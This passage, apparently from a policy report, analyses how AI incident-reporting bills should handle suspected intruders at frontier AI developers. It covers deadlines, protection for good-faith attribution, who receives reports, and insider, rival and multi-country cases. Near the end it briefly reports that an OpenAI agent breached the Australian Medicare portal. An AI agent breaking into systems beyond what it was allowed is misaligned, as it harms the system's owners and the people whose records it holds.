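In this example, the October entry depends on evidence from another victim that the agency passed to the developer. If the developer had decided in July that no state was involved and filed nothing, nobody would have known to pass the evidence on.

If a developer confidently names the wrong intruder, officials could pursue the wrong suspect. The form should therefore allow "unknown" at first, and the agency needs a way to check later answers. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records and issue subpoenas, but only to find out whether the developer had complied with the act. The FRONTIER Act gives the recipient of the reports no investigative powers, according to the Canary Institute's commentary.

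Checking also requires evidence. A third bill would make companies preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry, and would let regulators shut down dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

A duty to update a report should last longer than the investigation. Moran's bill requires supplementary reports as "additional material information" becomes available and sets no end date, so a developer would have to report a sponsor it discovered a year later. Companies may reasonably object to a duty that never ends. A rule could limit the duty to two years after the incident closes, the period for which CISA's draft would require companies to keep evidence. After that, companies would only have to report new evidence of a foreign sponsor.

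Extra time is justified for identifying the intruder but not for the first notice. A developer could have 72 hours to send the notice and 30 days to file its first full assessment of who was responsible, with one 30-day extension if the agency agreed. It would have to file the assessment by day 60 at the latest, even if the intruder was still unknown. The bank rule described earlier also allows 30 days and a 30-day extension, but it lets a bank without a suspect delay the report itself.

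### Mistakes, secrecy and lawsuits

A company will write down its suspicions only if the penalty for an honest error is small. Moran's bill partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to design the rules for cases in which facts are incomplete, and by making good faith a factor in setting the penalty, which can reach $2 million for each day of a violation. But it does not expressly protect a developer that names the wrong intruder. A drafter could add a sentence exempting good-faith attributions from penalties, while keeping the penalties for concealment and knowingly false statements.

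Aviation offers some evidence that this works. Crews who promptly volunteer a near miss almost always escape discipline, and the Canary Institute credits the practice with helping to reduce commercial aviation's fatal accidents to about one per 100 million flights. The practice probably explains only part of that record, since many other things make flying safe. Pilots who report a near miss also usually have little to hide from competitors.

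Moran's bill gives developers more protection from lawsuits. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer that filed it, and the government could not use the report's contents to regulate or punish the developer. Public records laws would not apply. A plaintiff or prosecutor could still rely on the same facts if they obtained them independently, for example from the company's server logs, and officials could use a report to respond to a danger. This balance seems sensible. The main drawback is that people harmed by a breach may never learn that a report exists.

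These protections cover the developer but not the people it names. A prosecutor could use the report against an employee the company wrongly suspected, so names should go only to investigators. Copies shared more widely should use "insider" or "unknown" instead.

Protecting employees also matters, because some may disagree with their executives about who the intruder was. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public use its confidential reporting channel, but its sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the earlier discussion draft. An employee who used the channel could therefore lose their job for it.

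### What a suspicion can usefully change

A suspicion about the intruder can help decide who reads the report first. Moran's bill would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce, and the FRONTIER Act would send them to a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the same department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill to shut down dangerous models would send them to the Department of Homeland Security. The Commerce Department would need a quick way to pass suspected espionage cases to the FBI, and Moran's bill allows it to share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It would be safer for one office to receive all reports and forward them, because a developer that chose the recipient and failed to recognize a spy would send the report to the wrong agency.

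A suspicion can also shorten the deadline. A drafter might require notice within 24 hours if the developer has any reason to suspect a foreign state or an insider, since either may still be destroying evidence. This gives the developer a small incentive not to suspect them, but that would delay the notice by only two days. Officials would still hear about a state intrusion by the third day, even if the developer had not recognised it as one.

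The drafter also has to define a foreign state. An amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists theft of AI by a "covered nation" as a separate danger from vulnerability to unauthorised access by anyone. In federal law, the term means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A fast deadline limited to those four would not apply to a suspected agent of Saudi Arabia, the country American prosecutors have linked to the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. The gap would be far worse if the list determined whether a developer had to report at all.

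Finally, a rule can use the intruder's suspected identity to help decide when to tell the public. An announcement would alert a spy who is still under surveillance, so an agency might ask the developer to wait. An extortionist already knows that the company has noticed, so there is less reason to keep quiet. This will soon matter more, because Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and listed companies must disclose material breaches within days. Any delay should have a fixed end and should not apply to warnings that customers need to protect themselves, which DigiNotar's users never received.

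### Three drafts and four hard cases

To compare the three kinds of rule, suppose a legislature is choosing between these drafts:

- Attribution-based: the developer must report within 72 hours of concluding that a foreign state was probably behind an intrusion.
- Event-based: the developer must report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that someone without permission reached a listed asset.
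- Two-part: the trigger is the same as in the event-based draft, but suspicion of a foreign state or an insider cuts the deadline to 24 hours, and suspected identity can change who receives the report.

| Hard case | Attribution-based | Event-based | Two-part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder may work for the government receiving the report | No report | Report to that government | Report to an independent recipient |
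| Suspected insider | No report without signs of a foreign sponsor | Report within 72 hours | Report within 24 hours, with the name restricted |
| Suspected rival developer | No report unless a state seems to be behind the rival | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, kept from the rival |
| Developer with offices in several countries | A duty in some countries but perhaps not others | A report in each country | A report in each country, with restrictions on sharing |

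An American developer might find signs that its intruder works for the American government. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped links between Google's data centres. But such signs may mislead, since other states' hackers have used EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool attributed to the NSA. A developer that wrongly blamed the NSA would have no duty to report under the attribution-based draft, because its own government is not a foreign state, and the real culprit would escape notice.

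The event-based draft would send the report to the government even when the government is the suspect, and the report might reveal how the company detected the intruder. The two-part draft could instead send it to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. A developer might claim to suspect the government just to avoid the FBI, so it should have to give its evidence. The independent recipient should forward the report once it has ruled the government out. Moran's bill has a simpler safeguard. The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders, including the chairs of both intelligence committees, about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or continuing. The developer would not have to accuse anyone, but the suspected government would still see the report first.

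Whether a rule covers insiders depends heavily on its wording. A trigger based only on "unauthorized access" would not cover an engineer who is allowed to open the model weights and copies them onto a private drive. Both House bills avoid this problem by listing theft or exfiltration separately. Neither would clearly cover a microphone hidden behind a conference-room television, because the person who plants it need not touch a model or a computer. A rule meant to protect research has to cover recording it as well as copying it.

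Reporting quickly helps because an insider may be able to delete logs or learn of the investigation from a colleague. For the same reason, the notice should come from someone outside the suspect's team, such as the company's general counsel. But the 24-hour deadline makes it more likely that a developer will name an innocent person, which is another reason to restrict access to the name.

If a developer suspects a rival, its report could reach that rival. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the threat information they share only for listed safety and security purposes, but a member that suspected another would still be giving its evidence to the suspect. The same would happen if the industry set up its own regulator to receive the reports. The event-based draft would send the report to the government, but officials could still pass a warning to the whole industry, including the rival.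 The two-part draft could let the developer mark the report so that officials checked before sharing it.

Developers could also abuse the identity field to accuse competitors. Protecting honest mistakes makes this easier, though the penalty for knowingly false statements would deter the most blatant attempts. The agency could ask the accused company to search its own logs, as OpenAI eventually did after Hugging Face's breach. GovAI recommends better ways of tracing AI agents to their developers, which would help when a competitor's software, rather than its staff, had broken in.

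Suppose a developer has offices in San Francisco, London and Paris, and someone copies training code from its London servers. If the developer suspects the French intelligence service, and all three countries require reports only when the suspected intruder is foreign, it would have to report the theft in the United States and Britain but not in France. French officials might therefore not know about it.

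Event-based laws would require a report in all three, with different forms and deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this burden in the United States by replacing the state reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it could not bind other countries. The developer also needs to know whom to tell. Fischer and Presta recount that after an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, the company notified the government by emailing a general public inbox. Each country could fix that by publishing a single contact point staffed around the clock.

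The two-part draft could limit who sees a report, for instance by barring British officials from sharing it with the French government until they had checked the suspicion. It could not excuse the developer from reporting in France if French law required it, and the French authority might then alert the suspects. Only an agreement between governments could settle that. On 28 October 2026, at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He wanted countries and companies to learn from one another's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Governments could share lessons from a closed case fairly easily, but they would be much more reluctant to share an open case in which another member of the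 pilot was a suspect.
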